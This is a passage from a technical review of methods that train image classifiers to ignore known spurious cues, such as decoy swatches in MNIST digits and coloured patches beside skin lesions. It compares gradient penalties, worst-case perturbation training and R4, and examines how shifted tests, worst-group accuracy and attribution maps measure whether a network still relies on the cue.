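This happens because independent noise averages out. One masked feature with noise of variance 1 is less reliable than the legitimate feature, whose noise has variance 0.1. But the mean of 392 such features has a noise variance of only about 0.003, so the model can predict the answer from it almost perfectly. The proof leaves out the loss on the unperturbed images. Including it with equal weight gives K/(K + 2D), which is 0.83 for D = 1 and 0.013 for D = 392.

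An exact worst-case search would avoid this failure. The worst perturbation moves all the masked features in the same direction, so the output shifts by κ times their total weight, however many there are. With K = 10 and κ = 1, the best linear model under such a search gives the masked features zero weight at any D. The proposition therefore applies to random noise. Heo and colleagues have the same concern about the other approximations because the inner maximum of a deep network is hard to find when there are many masked pixels.

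For this reason, they combine the two approaches by adding the gradient penalty to the perturbation loss, which gives PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg and IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg. The linear example supports this reasoning less well than it seems to, because Avg-Ex and the gradient penalty are equivalent in a linear model. Noise of variance σ² adds exactly σ² times the sum of the squared masked weights to the expected loss. At D = 392, a gradient penalty with λ = 1000 would raise the legitimate weight to 0.96, but so would noise of variance 1000.

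Heo and colleagues provide better support with gradients measured on their version of the decoy digits, in which the decoy fills half the image. The IBP-Ex network's median gradient on the decoy was 6.7, about 3,000 times that of the gradient-penalized network. But the decoy gradient was only 5 per cent of the digit gradient for IBP-Ex, compared with about a quarter for the gradient-penalized network. IBP-Ex had shifted the network's reliance to the digit while leaving it sensitive to the decoy, whereas the gradient penalty had reduced sensitivity to both. Combining the two methods worked far better on these digits than using either alone.

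### Penalizing the gradient over a neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues fold the two ideas into a single term. Their method, R4 (for "robustly right for the right reasons"), keeps the gradient penalty but evaluates it at the worst point in a neighbourhood of each image:

$$\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\kappa}\big\|m_n\odot\nabla_x f(x_n+m_n\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

The staircase has to climb somewhere between two training shades, and a maximum over the whole stretch finds that slope.

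Ghitu and colleagues justify the objective with the Taylor expansion from the previous section. If the masked gradient never exceeds δ* in the neighbourhood, the first-order term is at most δ*κ. They bound the second-order term by δ*κ²/2, which gives a total of δ*κ(1 + κ/2). For the second-order bound, they claim that a limit on the gradient "trivially" limits the second derivatives too. This is false, because the slope of sin(ω*x*)/ω never exceeds 1 but its second derivative can be as large as ω.

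The conclusion holds without that step. Along the straight line from the original image to the altered one, the output can change by at most the largest slope times the distance, which is δ*κ. This makes the argument for R4 simpler than the published one and the bound tighter.

They also compare R4 with IBP-Ex on a linear model with *k* masked features. Their bound on the size of the masked weights grows with √*k* for IBP-Ex but not for R4. The √*k* appears because the proof perturbs one feature at a time, and it disappears if all *k* are perturbed together, as in IBP-Ex. The comparison also uses one symbol for two quantities, the change in the output for IBP-Ex and the size of the gradient for R4. The comparison therefore does not establish an advantage for R4 with many masked features.

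The two methods differ in how they treat harmless sensitivity to the swatch. The perturbation loss is low as long as the network stays confident in the right answer, even if the swatch still changes the class scores. R4 penalizes those changes whether or not they could make the answer wrong.

Like the min-max objective, R4 needs an approximation of its maximum:

- Rand-R4 samples random perturbations of the masked pixels and keeps the worst result.
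- Adv-R4 searches by gradient steps, as PGD-Ex does, but looks for the largest effect on the gradient instead of on the loss. As written, the search starts at the training image itself, where that effect is zero and gives no direction to follow, so an implementation presumably needs a random start.
- Cert-R4 passes intervals through the network and then back through the gradient calculation. The result is a range that contains the gradient at every point in the neighbourhood.

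The objective limits the *size* of the masked gradient, but the rules for images measure how much the gradient *changes* from its value at the original image. If a network's score rises in proportion to the shade, its gradient is the same everywhere, so a penalty on change alone would not discourage this shortcut, although the stated objective would. Adding the ordinary gradient penalty would fix this, because the gradient's size anywhere in the neighbourhood is at most its size at the original image plus the size of the change.

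Words cannot be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so for text Ghitu and colleagues replace words from a list of known misleading ones with others from the same list. The methods for text use the size of the gradient, as in the objective. The replacement protects only against words on the list.

### Guarantees, cost and network size

Heo and colleagues timed training on the skin-lesion images relative to the unpenalized model. Ghitu and colleagues give only an operation count for Cert-R4.

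| Method | Treatment of the worst case within κ | Training time (unpenalized = 1) | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Ignores it | 2.3 | Up to ResNet-18 and BERT |
| Avg-Ex | Averages over noise | Grows with the number of draws | Small networks |
| PGD-Ex | May underestimate the loss | 4.9 | Up to ResNet-18 |
| IBP-Ex | Never underestimates the loss | 2.2 | Fewer than four layers advised |
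| PGD-Ex+Grad-Reg | As PGD-Ex | 7.0 | Up to ResNet-18 |
| IBP-Ex+Grad-Reg | As IBP-Ex | 3.5 | As IBP-Ex |
| Rand-R4, Adv-R4 | May underestimate the gradient's change | Grows with samples or steps | Up to ResNet-18 and BERT |
| Cert-R4 | Never underestimates the gradient's change | Interval passes cost at most 4 times normal ones | Small networks |

The interval methods have no results on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, or BERT, a language model, though both are small by the standards of 2026. Ghitu and colleagues also found that Cert-R4's accuracy fell quickly when they changed the number of layers from the one they had tuned it for, and they suggest that it may need retuning for every new architecture.

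Only the interval methods can prove anything, and each proof holds for one image, within one radius and for the pixels that its mask covers. Training encourages such proofs on the training images but does not guarantee them for new ones, and checking a new image requires a mask for it. A larger radius can also do harm, because large perturbations destroy legitimate evidence if the mask covers part of the lesion or the digit. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks drawn too large did more harm than any other mask error they tried.

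### Follow-up work

In 2026, Chen and colleagues extended adversarial training to explanations. Their method, EGAT, searches for a harmful perturbation in ten steps and penalizes the resulting changes in the prediction and the Grad-CAM heat map. They ran it on ResNet-50, a deeper network than any in the table, and reported that it increased training time by 16 per cent.

Their analysis adds the assumption missing from the R4 argument, a limit *L* on how fast the gradient can change. With this limit, the predictions for two images with the same object and different backgrounds differ by at most the size of the background gradient at the training image times the distance between the backgrounds, plus *L*/2 times that distance squared. If *L* is 2, the second term is 0.0004 at a distance of 0.02 and 1 at a distance of 1.

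EGAT perturbs each pixel by at most 0.02, far less than replacing a background would require, and it perturbs the whole image instead of a masked region. The method is therefore better suited to defending against attacks than to removing a known confounder. Chen and colleagues also avoid human masks by using a greyscale copy of each image as the target for its heat map. A bright patch beside a lesion stays bright in greyscale, so this target would reward attention to the patch.

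*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) also uses no human masks. Its method, SS-CA, uses attribution to find compact regions that change the model's decision, then trains on copies of the images with those regions altered.

The simplest way to train against changes in the confounder is to erase everything outside the object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared this with explanation penalties, using clothing images pasted onto photographs. Adding object-only copies to the training data raised accuracy on shifted tests by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, against at most 1.6 for the penalties. The benefit was weaker when the confounder was a colour cast over the whole image, since no mask can separate the cast from the object. Erasing also covers only one value of the confounder, so a network that also trains on the original images can learn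 to use the confounder when it is present and the object when it is not. A perturbation loss with a large enough radius would prevent this.

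## What a test on shifted data can show

A test with random shades would easily reveal the staircase network's dependence. Other dependences are harder to find, and whether a test reveals them is largely determined by how the experimenter alters the confounder.

### Five ways to alter the confounder

One option is to randomize the shortcut. In Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues give each test digit a swatch whose shade is unrelated to the digit. Dembinsky and colleagues, who use images of ten kinds of clothing, reassign their planted cues so that a cue matches the label only one time in ten. Randomizing the shade exposes any use of it to tell digits apart, but not reliance on the swatch's presence. Every Decoy MNIST image has a swatch, in training and in testing, so a network that works only when a swatch is present would pass this test. Also testing on digits without swatches would reveal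 the failure.

Alternatively, the experimenter can give the confounder the value of another class. Heo and colleagues attach the decoy of a different, randomly chosen digit to each test image. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, sort coloured digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), match the colour to the class in training, and reverse the colours in the test. Since the confounder never indicates the right class, a network that follows it is never right by luck. With only two classes, however, the reversed colours still predict the class perfectly, so a high score could come from a network that ignores the colour or from one that answers the opposite of what the colour indicates.

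Testing on images without the confounder can understate a classifier's dependence on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of their dog photographs and 20 per cent of their cat photographs, then trained classifiers to tell dogs from cats. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random dog above a random cat, here multiplied by 100. When the watermark appeared on half of each class, the confounded classifier scored 79.0, against 88.6 for one trained on such balanced images. When no image had a watermark, it scored 86.3, against 89.8 for one trained without watermarks. The gap was therefore 9.6 points in the first test and 3.5 in the second. In a parallel experiment with the brightness of the whole image as the confounder, the gaps were about 25 and 3 points. One likely reason for the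 smaller gap without the confounder is that removing the watermark from every image removes the same evidence for "dog" from all of them, which changes the scores but largely preserves their order.

Removal would also miss a network that uses the confounder when it is there and the object when it is not.

An experimenter can truly remove a confounder only if they planted it and still have the original images. Otherwise they must replace it with something, usually a constant. Ross and colleagues joined four measurements of iris flowers to thirty from breast-cancer samples, so that either set predicted the class, and then tested without the iris measurements. Accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent. But a network with 34 inputs still needs four numbers in place of the iris measurements, and zeros there would describe a flower without petals instead of marking the measurements as missing.

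The choice of constant matters for images too. The average of the ten training shades in Decoy MNIST is 142.5, halfway between the shades for 4 and 5, so a network that followed the shade would answer 4 or 5 on every image filled with that average. Heo and colleagues filled the backgrounds of their leaf images and the patches in their lesion images with a mean colour. This exposes reliance on the region's texture or colour but can miss reliance on its shape, because a disc of uniform colour beside a lesion still shows where the patch was.

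Noise leaves even more of the confounder in place. Heo and colleagues use it in a measure called relative core sensitivity, which compares accuracy with noise on the irrelevant pixels, acc^(C)^, to accuracy with noise on the relevant ones, acc^(S)^:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = 100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)}-\mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\;1-\bar a)}$$

Here *ā* is the average of the two accuracies, and the denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 give a score of 50. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, which hides fine texture but not a broad area of uniform shade. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average over a swatch of 16 noisy pixels is off by about 0.06. Neighbouring digits' shades are 0.1 apart, so a network could still identify the shade more than half the time. If the decoy fills half the image, the average over its 392 pixels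 is off by only 0.013, so a network could rely entirely on the decoy and lose almost no accuracy when noise covers it.

Any alteration can also lower accuracy because it is unfamiliar. Clark and colleagues' classifier trained without watermarks could not have learned the shortcut, yet its score fell from 89.8 on plain images to 87.1 when half of them had a watermark. Large amounts of noise and flat grey backgrounds are probably even more unfamiliar to a network than a faint watermark. Researchers therefore need a control, such as a network that has never seen the confounder, to attribute a drop to the shortcut.

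Dembinsky and colleagues also test networks on inputs that contain only the shortcut. They subtract accuracy on these inputs from accuracy on inputs that contain only the object, and call the difference foreground preference. A network that scores 70 per cent on objects alone and 90 per cent on shortcuts alone has a preference of −20 points. This measures what the network can extract from each part in isolation. A network could recognize the shortcut well but ignore it whenever an object is visible, in which case the score would overstate its reliance on the shortcut. The difference can also rise either because the network got worse at using the shortcut or because it got better at recognizing objects, so Dembinsky and colleagues read it alongside the two accuracies.

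### From an accuracy to a share of images

With a simple model, one can turn a shifted accuracy into an estimate of how much a network depends on the confounder. Suppose a network follows the decoy on a share *q* of the images, and on the rest identifies the digit from its shape with accuracy *a*. With *K* classes, its accuracy depends on the decoys in the test:

$$\begin{aligned}A_{\text{matched}} &= a(1-q)+q\\ A_{\text{random}} &= a(1-q)+q/K\\ A_{\text{wrong}} &= a(1-q)\end{aligned}$$

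A matched decoy agrees with the label, as in training. With *K* classes, a random decoy agrees with it one time in *K*, and a wrong-class decoy never does. Ross and colleagues' unpenalized network scored 55 per cent on random shades, and the same architecture scored 96 per cent on ordinary MNIST. If the network followed the swatch on a fraction *q* of the images and classified the rest with 96 per cent accuracy, then 0.96(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 0.55, so *q* is about 0.48.

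If the swatch had always pointed to a wrong digit, the same network would have scored 0.96 × 0.52, or 50 per cent. Applying the formula for random shades to a 55 per cent score from a wrong-class test would therefore overestimate *q*, which should be 0.43. The table gives percentages for *a* = 0.96.

| *q* | Matched | Random, ten classes | Random, two classes | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
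| 0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.05 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| 0.48 | 97.9 | 54.7 | 73.9 | 49.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

With ten classes, random and wrong-class decoys give similar results. With two classes, as in the skin lesion and leaf problems, a random decoy matches the true class half the time, so the same dependence on the decoy lowers accuracy less than half as much as it does with wrong-class decoys.

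Sampling error hides small values of *q*. On the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, an accuracy of 96 per cent has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Dividing two standard errors, 0.4 points, by 0.86 gives a *q* of about 0.5 per cent. A network that followed the swatch on fewer than about 50 of the 10,000 images would therefore look the same as one that ignored it. Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. Friedrich and colleagues report standard deviations over five runs of 0.1 points for their best methods on decoy digits and several points for other methods on decoy clothing.

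### Where the mixture breaks down

The model's weakest assumption is that the network's reliance on the decoy is unrelated to how hard the digit is. A network is likely to rely more on the swatch when the handwriting is unclear. Suppose it follows the swatch only on the 4 per cent of digits that it cannot otherwise identify. It then scores 96.4 per cent with random shades, slightly better than a network that ignores the swatch, and 96.0 per cent with wrong-class shades. Comparing these scores with the ordinary-MNIST baseline would not reveal the shortcut, even though *q* is 4 per cent.

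Comparing the same network's accuracy on matched and random decoys avoids this mistake. The gap between the two is always *q*(1 − 1/*K*), whatever the value of *a* and however the followed images are chosen. Here the network would score 100 per cent on matched decoys, so the gap is 3.6 points, and dividing by 0.9 recovers the 4 per cent. For wrong-class decoys the gap is *q*. Ross and colleagues give a training accuracy of 99.6 per cent for the unpenalized network. If matched test accuracy is the same, *q* is 0.50. This is close to the earlier estimate of 0.48, which is reassuring because that estimate assumed that a network trained on decoys reads handwriting as well as one trained without them. If its accuracy on the handwriting were only 80 per cent, the 55 per cent score would imply a *q* of 0.36.

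Real networks add up evidence rather than switch between two rules, so the decoy may contribute to the scores on every image while deciding the answer on only a few. Say a wrong-class decoy reduces the correct class's lead over its rival from 3 to 1 in raw scores. In a two-class problem, the correct class's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73, and the answer remains correct. If the digits were blurred and the leads smaller, the same influence would change many answers. The *q* measured on clean digits is then too low for harsher conditions, and this cannot be seen from accuracy alone.

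Two measurements come closer to the definition of removal. One is to count how many answers change when the swatch does. This count leaves out errors on the handwriting, so even 20 changed answers in 10,000 are evidence that the network uses the swatch. The other, used by Hong and colleagues, is to feed the model 100 random values for the shortcut and take the standard deviation of its outputs, which should be zero if the model ignores the shortcut. In a linear model with its other inputs fixed and a shortcut of variance 1, this standard deviation equals the absolute value of the shortcut's weight. Hong and colleagues use small models and a shortcut that is a single number. Applying their method to images would require choosing which alternative patches or backgrounds to sample.

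### Averages and worst groups

A network can have high average accuracy while failing on one kind of image. Heo and colleagues' lesion dataset has 19,372 non-cancerous images and 2,282 cancerous ones, so a network that labels every image non-cancerous is 89 per cent accurate. The average of its accuracies on the two labels is only 50 per cent, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

A shortcut concentrates errors in particular groups of images. In the mean-shade fill example, a network that followed only the shade and always answered 4 would get every 4 right and every other digit wrong. Its average accuracy would be about 10 per cent, the same as random guessing, but its accuracy on each digit would show that it always answered 4. Heo and colleagues group the decoy digits by their ten labels and the non-cancerous lesion images by whether they have a coloured patch. They divide the lesion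 images this way because a network that treats the patch as a sign of health tends to misjudge healthy lesions without one. An average that includes the many easy, patched images hides much of this failure.

However, worst-group accuracy covers only the groups present in the test data, and no cancerous image in that dataset has a patch. A network could answer "not cancerous" whenever it detects a patch, judge all other lesions well, and so do well on all three groups. It would still miss every cancer with a patch beside it. Detecting this failure requires pasting patches onto cancerous images, which is a wrong-class test.

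Worst-group accuracy is also noisier than average accuracy. Heo and colleagues held out 15 per cent of the lesion images for testing, including about 340 cancerous ones. At 70 per cent accuracy, the standard error on that group is 2.5 points, so differences of three or four points between methods mean little unless they recur over several runs. Taking the minimum of noisy figures also tends to understate accuracy on the worst group. If a network's true accuracy were 96 per cent on each of the ten digits, its lowest measured accuracy on 1,000 images per digit would typically be about 95 per cent. Averaging worst-group accuracy over training runs has a similar effect. If one run scores 60 and 70 per cent on two groups and another scores 70 and 60, both groups average 65, but the average worst-group accuracy is 60. Heo and colleagues report the average worst-group accuracy and note that it can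 differ from the lowest group average.

Higher worst-group accuracy does not by itself prove that a network uses the patch less. Two explanation penalties in the comparison raised accuracy on unpatched healthy lesions but lowered it on cancers. A general shift towards answering "not cancerous" could partly explain this pattern, since it would have both effects regardless of how the network uses the patch.

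### Attribution scores as evidence

If the training penalty used the same attribution method, it is circular to check whether the explanation still highlights the confounder instead of running a shifted test. An explanation that no longer highlights the confounder would show only that training minimized its loss.

The gradient penalty gave a perfect wrong-reason score when measured by input gradients, but a much worse one by LIME. When Friedrich and colleagues penalized Grad-CAM instead, the score was 1.5 per cent by Grad-CAM, 12 by input gradients and 33 by LIME. They describe this as overfitting to the explainer used in training. They also note that scores by the other methods fell too. The gradient penalty, for instance, lowered the score by Grad-CAM from 39 to 13 per cent.

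Changing to another attribution method helps only if it differs enough from the first. Dembinsky and colleagues penalized plain input gradients, then examined the trained networks with six methods. The improvement in the maps carried over to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and to integrated gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the input and record how the output responds. Those three methods run something like a small shifted test on every image, so it is harder to improve their maps without changing the network's behaviour.

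But even an attribution method that played no part in training may give poor evidence of what a classifier relies on. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, none of them a plain input gradient, to their cat and dog classifiers. All five assigned the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, whether the watermark had been informative in training, uninformative or absent. The presence of a visible watermark in the test image explained between 42 and 72 per cent of the variation in this measure, while whether the classifier had learned from confounded or balanced images explained at most 3 per cent. When Clark and colleagues encoded dark pixels as high numbers instead of low ones, which changes nothing in the picture, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it.

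Clark and colleagues show that attribution on the confounder can be high in a network that never learned to use it. This can happen with integrated gradients because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline, usually black, so a bright watermark gets a large score even from a modest gradient. An attribution score can therefore overstate or understate a network's reliance on the confounder. Clark and colleagues did not test networks trained with an explanation penalty, for which the maps might behave differently.

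### Choosing the model

Every method here has settings to choose, such as λ₁ or the radius κ. Choosing them by accuracy on a validation set, which is data held out for this purpose, favours the shortcut if that set contains the confounder. In the table above, a network with *q* = 0.48 scores 97.9 per cent on matched decoys and a network that ignores them scores 96.0, so choosing by validation accuracy would pick the network that uses the shortcut.

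Ross and colleagues' alternative is to balance the two loss terms. Its great advantage is that it needs no shifted data, but their evidence for it is a plot in which the balanced region has the highest test accuracy. The same may not hold on a different dataset, and checking would require the shifted data that the rule is meant to avoid.

Heo and colleagues validate their decoy models on images with wrong-class decoys, like those in the test. This shows whether some setting makes the method work, which is an easier test than whether someone could find that setting without such images. The difference matters because the gradient penalty was sensitive to its weight, λ, on these digits. In one set of runs, average accuracy was 39 per cent at λ = 5, 64 per cent at λ = 10 and 49 per cent at λ = 20. Someone without wrong-class decoy images would have had little chance of finding the best value.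 Someone who can make them for validation can also train on them, but then it is unclear why they would need the penalty.

Dembinsky and colleagues choose how strongly to apply each method by its accuracy on the same random-shortcut test that they report, which makes the methods look as good as possible. This would seriously weaken a claim that a penalty works, but their main finding is that penalties gain little, and the choice biases the results against that finding.

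The same dispute also arises in research on domain generalization, which studies how to predict well on data distributed differently from the training data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that a method without a strategy for selecting models is incomplete. They built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three selection criteria, and found that carefully implemented training on labels alone matched the state of the art on all the datasets. Much of the field's apparent progress could therefore have come from inconsistent experimental conditions, including how researchers chose their models.

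*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) partly defends the other methods. In its experiments, some networks with high validation accuracy did badly on the shifted test, which it attributes largely to the spurious correlation in the validation set. If so, DomainBed may underrate methods that do learn the right features, because its selection procedure discards their best networks. The paper also repeats DomainBed's recommendation that researchers label any result that relied on the test distribution for selection. The two positions are compatible, because a method that can find a network without the shortcut may still be of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the trained networks that is.

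The right strength for an explanation penalty can be hard to find even with good validation data. Hong and colleagues, who penalized a model's weights rather than its explanations, found that weak penalties left the shortcut in place, while very strong ones destroyed the model's ability to predict. On a text dataset in which negation words gave away the answer, penalties that reduced the model's reliance on those words also harmed its test performance.

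### Methods built for a known shift

A method can also exploit knowledge of how a test shifts the data. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. VQA-CP, a popular benchmark, rearranges an existing dataset so that the usual answer to questions that begin with the same words differs between training and testing. The paper argues that almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed specifically to do well on its shifted test set, and calls this an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

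Suppose that questions beginning "Is there a" mostly have the answer "yes" in training and "no" in the test. A method that discourages whatever answer was common in training would then score higher without making better use of the image. The gain would depend on its designers knowing the direction of the shift, and the same method would lower the score on a test where "yes" was still the most common answer.

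Explanation penalties openly use knowledge of the shift, since the mask marks exactly the region that the experimenter will alter. This is legitimate if the aim is to remove a known confounder, but it becomes a problem when a high score could have another cause. In a two-class test with reversed colours, for example, a network could score well by answering the opposite of the colour. It would then score worse on random colours and worst on the original ones, while a network that follows the colour would show the opposite order. A network scores the same on all three only if it ignores the colour or uses it too little for the test to detect.

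## Decoy digits and other constructed shortcuts

When researchers plant a shortcut themselves, they know where it is in every image. More importantly, they can train the same network on the data without it. That network's accuracy is what to expect if a penalty removes the shortcut and does no other damage. Studies of natural confounders usually lack this baseline.

### The experiments of 2017

Ross and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units. Its training and test accuracies were 98 and 96 per cent on plain MNIST, and 99.6 and 55 per cent on Decoy MNIST. With the gradient penalty and masks over the swatches, test accuracy returned to the level of the plain-MNIST network so, judging by accuracy alone, the network no longer relied on the swatches.

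The staircase network proves that a zero penalty does not guarantee this, but Decoy MNIST also has an easy solution that doesn't use the shortcut. Handwritten digits sit in the middle of MNIST images, so the 64 pixels that can hold a swatch are almost always black in the originals. If the first-layer weights from those pixels are zero, the swatch has no effect on the output at any shade, including shades absent from training, and the network loses almost no information about the digit. The penalty keeps falling as those weights shrink to zero, so gradient descent can reach this solution gradually.

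Iris-Cancer, which joins flower measurements to breast-cancer samples, has the same kind of solution in a simpler form, because the confounder always occupies the same four columns. Removing those columns from the test set lowered the unpenalized network's accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, but Ross and colleagues' penalized networks had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them. The dataset has only 100 examples, and each test set held about 33, so a single error moves the score by three points, but averaging over 350 random splits makes the result reliable. The experiment is a good check that the penalty works as designed, though deleting the four columns would have had the same effect.

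A third dataset consists of 5 by 5 images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class neither is true, so either rule classifies the images perfectly. Unpenalized networks learned the corner rule from every random start. When penalty masks covered the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 images with masks, 5 per cent of the dataset, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues found that the network used a mixture of both rules across a wide range of settings with weaker penalties or fewer masks, so the corner shortcut was reduced but not removed.

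"Right for the Right Reasons" identified which rule a network had learned from where its gradients were largest. A shifted test would have been stronger evidence, because each pixel takes only four colours, and a network's output could be flat around each colour yet still differ between them. The test would only have needed images that satisfy one rule and break the other.

The same paper describes a way to stop networks relying on the swatch without anyone marking it. After ordinary training, the method masks the pixels with the largest gradients (often those above two-thirds of the maximum) and trains a second network under that mask. On Decoy MNIST, one round recovered the plain-MNIST accuracy. The masks accumulate from round to round, and in the last round some networks relied on the swatch again, perhaps because the masks by then covered much of the handwriting. A person still has to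 decide which of the resulting networks is right, and training accuracy does not help because it favours the network that uses the decoy.

### The small swatch in later studies

Several groups have repeated the experiment with other networks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations where the studies report them. Every row but the last uses the gradient penalty as the correction.

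| Study and data | Unpenalized | Corrected | Trained without decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, digits | 55 | Matches the next column | 96 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, digits | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.1 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, clothing | 58.3 ± 2.5 | 89.4 ± 0.4 | 89.1 ± 0.5 |
| Ghitu and colleagues, digits | 63.9 ± 1.2 | 92.2 ± 0.7 | Not reported |
| Bekkemoen and Langseth, digits, four swatches | 72.5 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

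The unpenalized networks' accuracy ranges from 55 to 79 per cent on nearly the same digit task, so a network's reliance on the swatch depends heavily on its architecture and training. The gradient penalty recovered the full accuracy in both of Friedrich and colleagues' experiments. On clothing, the unpenalized network reached 99.5 per cent on its training images, while the network trained without decoys and the penalized network both reached 98.7, so the penalized network had lost the small advantage that the decoy gives in training.

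Two other explanation penalties did less well in that comparison. On digits, the Grad-CAM penalty reached 97.4 per cent and CDEP 97.1, close to the 98.8 of the network without decoys. On clothing they reached 78.6 and 76.7, with standard deviations of about 4 points, compared with 89.1 for the network without decoys. Their training accuracy on clothing was only about 90 per cent, so both penalties had made it harder to learn the garments. The networks probably also still used the decoy to some extent. Their training accuracy was 12 or 13 points above their test accuracy, compared with under 10 for the network without decoys, and a network that fits its training data less closely normally has a smaller gap.

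CDEP did better on its designers' own dataset. According to Heo and colleagues, all the methods in the original CDEP experiments performed about equally well on digits with a small decoy. On the coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues' penalty on single pixels moved the network from colour towards shape, though they claim only a reduction in its use of colour. The penalty makes colour harder to use but doesn't rule it out, because the network can still use combinations of pixels, and two neighbouring red pixels reveal the colour as surely as one does.

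Bekkemoen and Langseth put swatches of the shade that gives away the digit in all four corners of the image and tested how few masks were needed. Their network has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Training treats the masks as extra data in which activations in the last convolutional layer are zero wherever they overlap a swatch. With masks for 189 of the 54,000 training images, about 0.4 per cent, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 97.0 per cent, 1.7 points below that of the network trained on plain digits.

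A weakness of the comparison is that the uncorrected network trained for one epoch and the corrected one trained for 17 more. Bekkemoen and Langseth do not report results for 17 more epochs without masks. Further training on decoys that always match the label might well have increased the network's reliance on them, but it might also have improved its reading of handwriting.

They also measured the share of the attribution that fell on the swatches, using four methods. Before the correction, it was 8.0 per cent for input gradients, 7.8 for DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input), 6.3 for Grad-CAM and 18.1 for occlusion (which blanks out small squares). The four swatches cover 64 of 784 pixels, or 8.2 per cent of the image, so only occlusion gave them more than their share of the area, even though they had lowered the network's accuracy by 26 points.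 After the correction, all four shares fell to between 1.9 and 5.0 per cent.

### Half the image as a decoy

Because every method did well on the small swatch, Heo and colleagues built a harder version. Half of each image is a handwritten digit and the other half is a plain coloured block whose colour indicates the label. The halves swap sides at random. In the test images, the block has the colour of a different digit. The table gives average accuracy over the ten digits and accuracy on the worst digit, from three runs.

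| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 15.1 ± 1.3 | 10.5 ± 5.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 ± 1.7 | 46.2 ± 1.1 |
| CDEP | 14.5 ± 1.8 | 10.0 ± 0.7 |
| Integrated-gradients penalty | 26.7 ± 1.3 | 17.6 ± 1.2 |
| Avg-Ex (random noise) | 29.5 ± 0.3 | 19.5 ± 1.4 |
| PGD-Ex (worst-case search) | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 51.4 ± 0.3 |
| IBP-Ex (interval bounds) | 68.1 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 2.0 |
| PGD-Ex with integrated-gradients penalty | 80.5 ± 2.1 | 62.1 ± 6.8 |
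| PGD-Ex with CDEP | 84.8 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 1.6 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 96.9 ± 0.2 | 95.0 ± 0.6 |

Heo and colleagues describe the unpenalized result as only slightly better than random guessing. The network relied heavily on the wrong-class block, but not entirely. A network that always followed the block would score zero, so this one still used the handwriting to classify about one image in six.

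CDEP alone had no effect. It had worked on the small swatch, and Heo and colleagues think it failed here because the decoy was much larger. The integrated-gradients penalty did little better, possibly because integrated gradients with a black baseline give dark pixels small scores, so the penalty has little effect on a dark block even when the network responds strongly to it.

No single method came close to removing the shortcut. The gradient penalty averaged 72.5 per cent accuracy, but the network still got its worst digit wrong more than half the time. Combining the gradient penalty with other methods brought accuracy to 96.9 per cent, with the worst digit close behind. This network's accuracy on images without the block is not reported, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors come from reliance on the block or from ordinary misreadings. Accuracy on plain digits in the other studies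 ranges from 96 to 98.8 per cent, so there cannot be much reliance left.

CDEP did not help by itself, but adding it to PGD-Ex raised the score by 17 points. This is probably because PGD-Ex's search for the worst perturbation works badly over hundreds of masked pixels, and anything else that discourages the network from using those pixels makes the search easier. Not every explanation penalty helps PGD-Ex, though. In a small vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolutions, PGD-Ex scored 64.6 per cent alone and 63.1 with an added penalty on the attention maps. The attention penalty alone scored 19.0, and the unpenalized transformer scored 10.0.

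PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty needs a large radius κ, the limit on how far training may change each masked pixel. With the penalty weight λ fixed at 1, it scored 95.1 per cent at κ = 1 and 97.5 at κ = 4, but 58.5 at κ = 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 already lets training reach every decoy colour in the test, which would explain the high scores. At κ = 0.1 training stays close to the original colour, and the score was about the same as with κ set to almost zero (59.5).

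### An inconsistency in the reported results

In the same appendix, Heo and colleagues list the gradient penalty's average accuracy for six values of λ. The best is 64.1 per cent, well below the 72.5 per cent in their main results. The difference may come from weight decay, because they also tried four strengths of it for the main results but varied only λ in the appendix.

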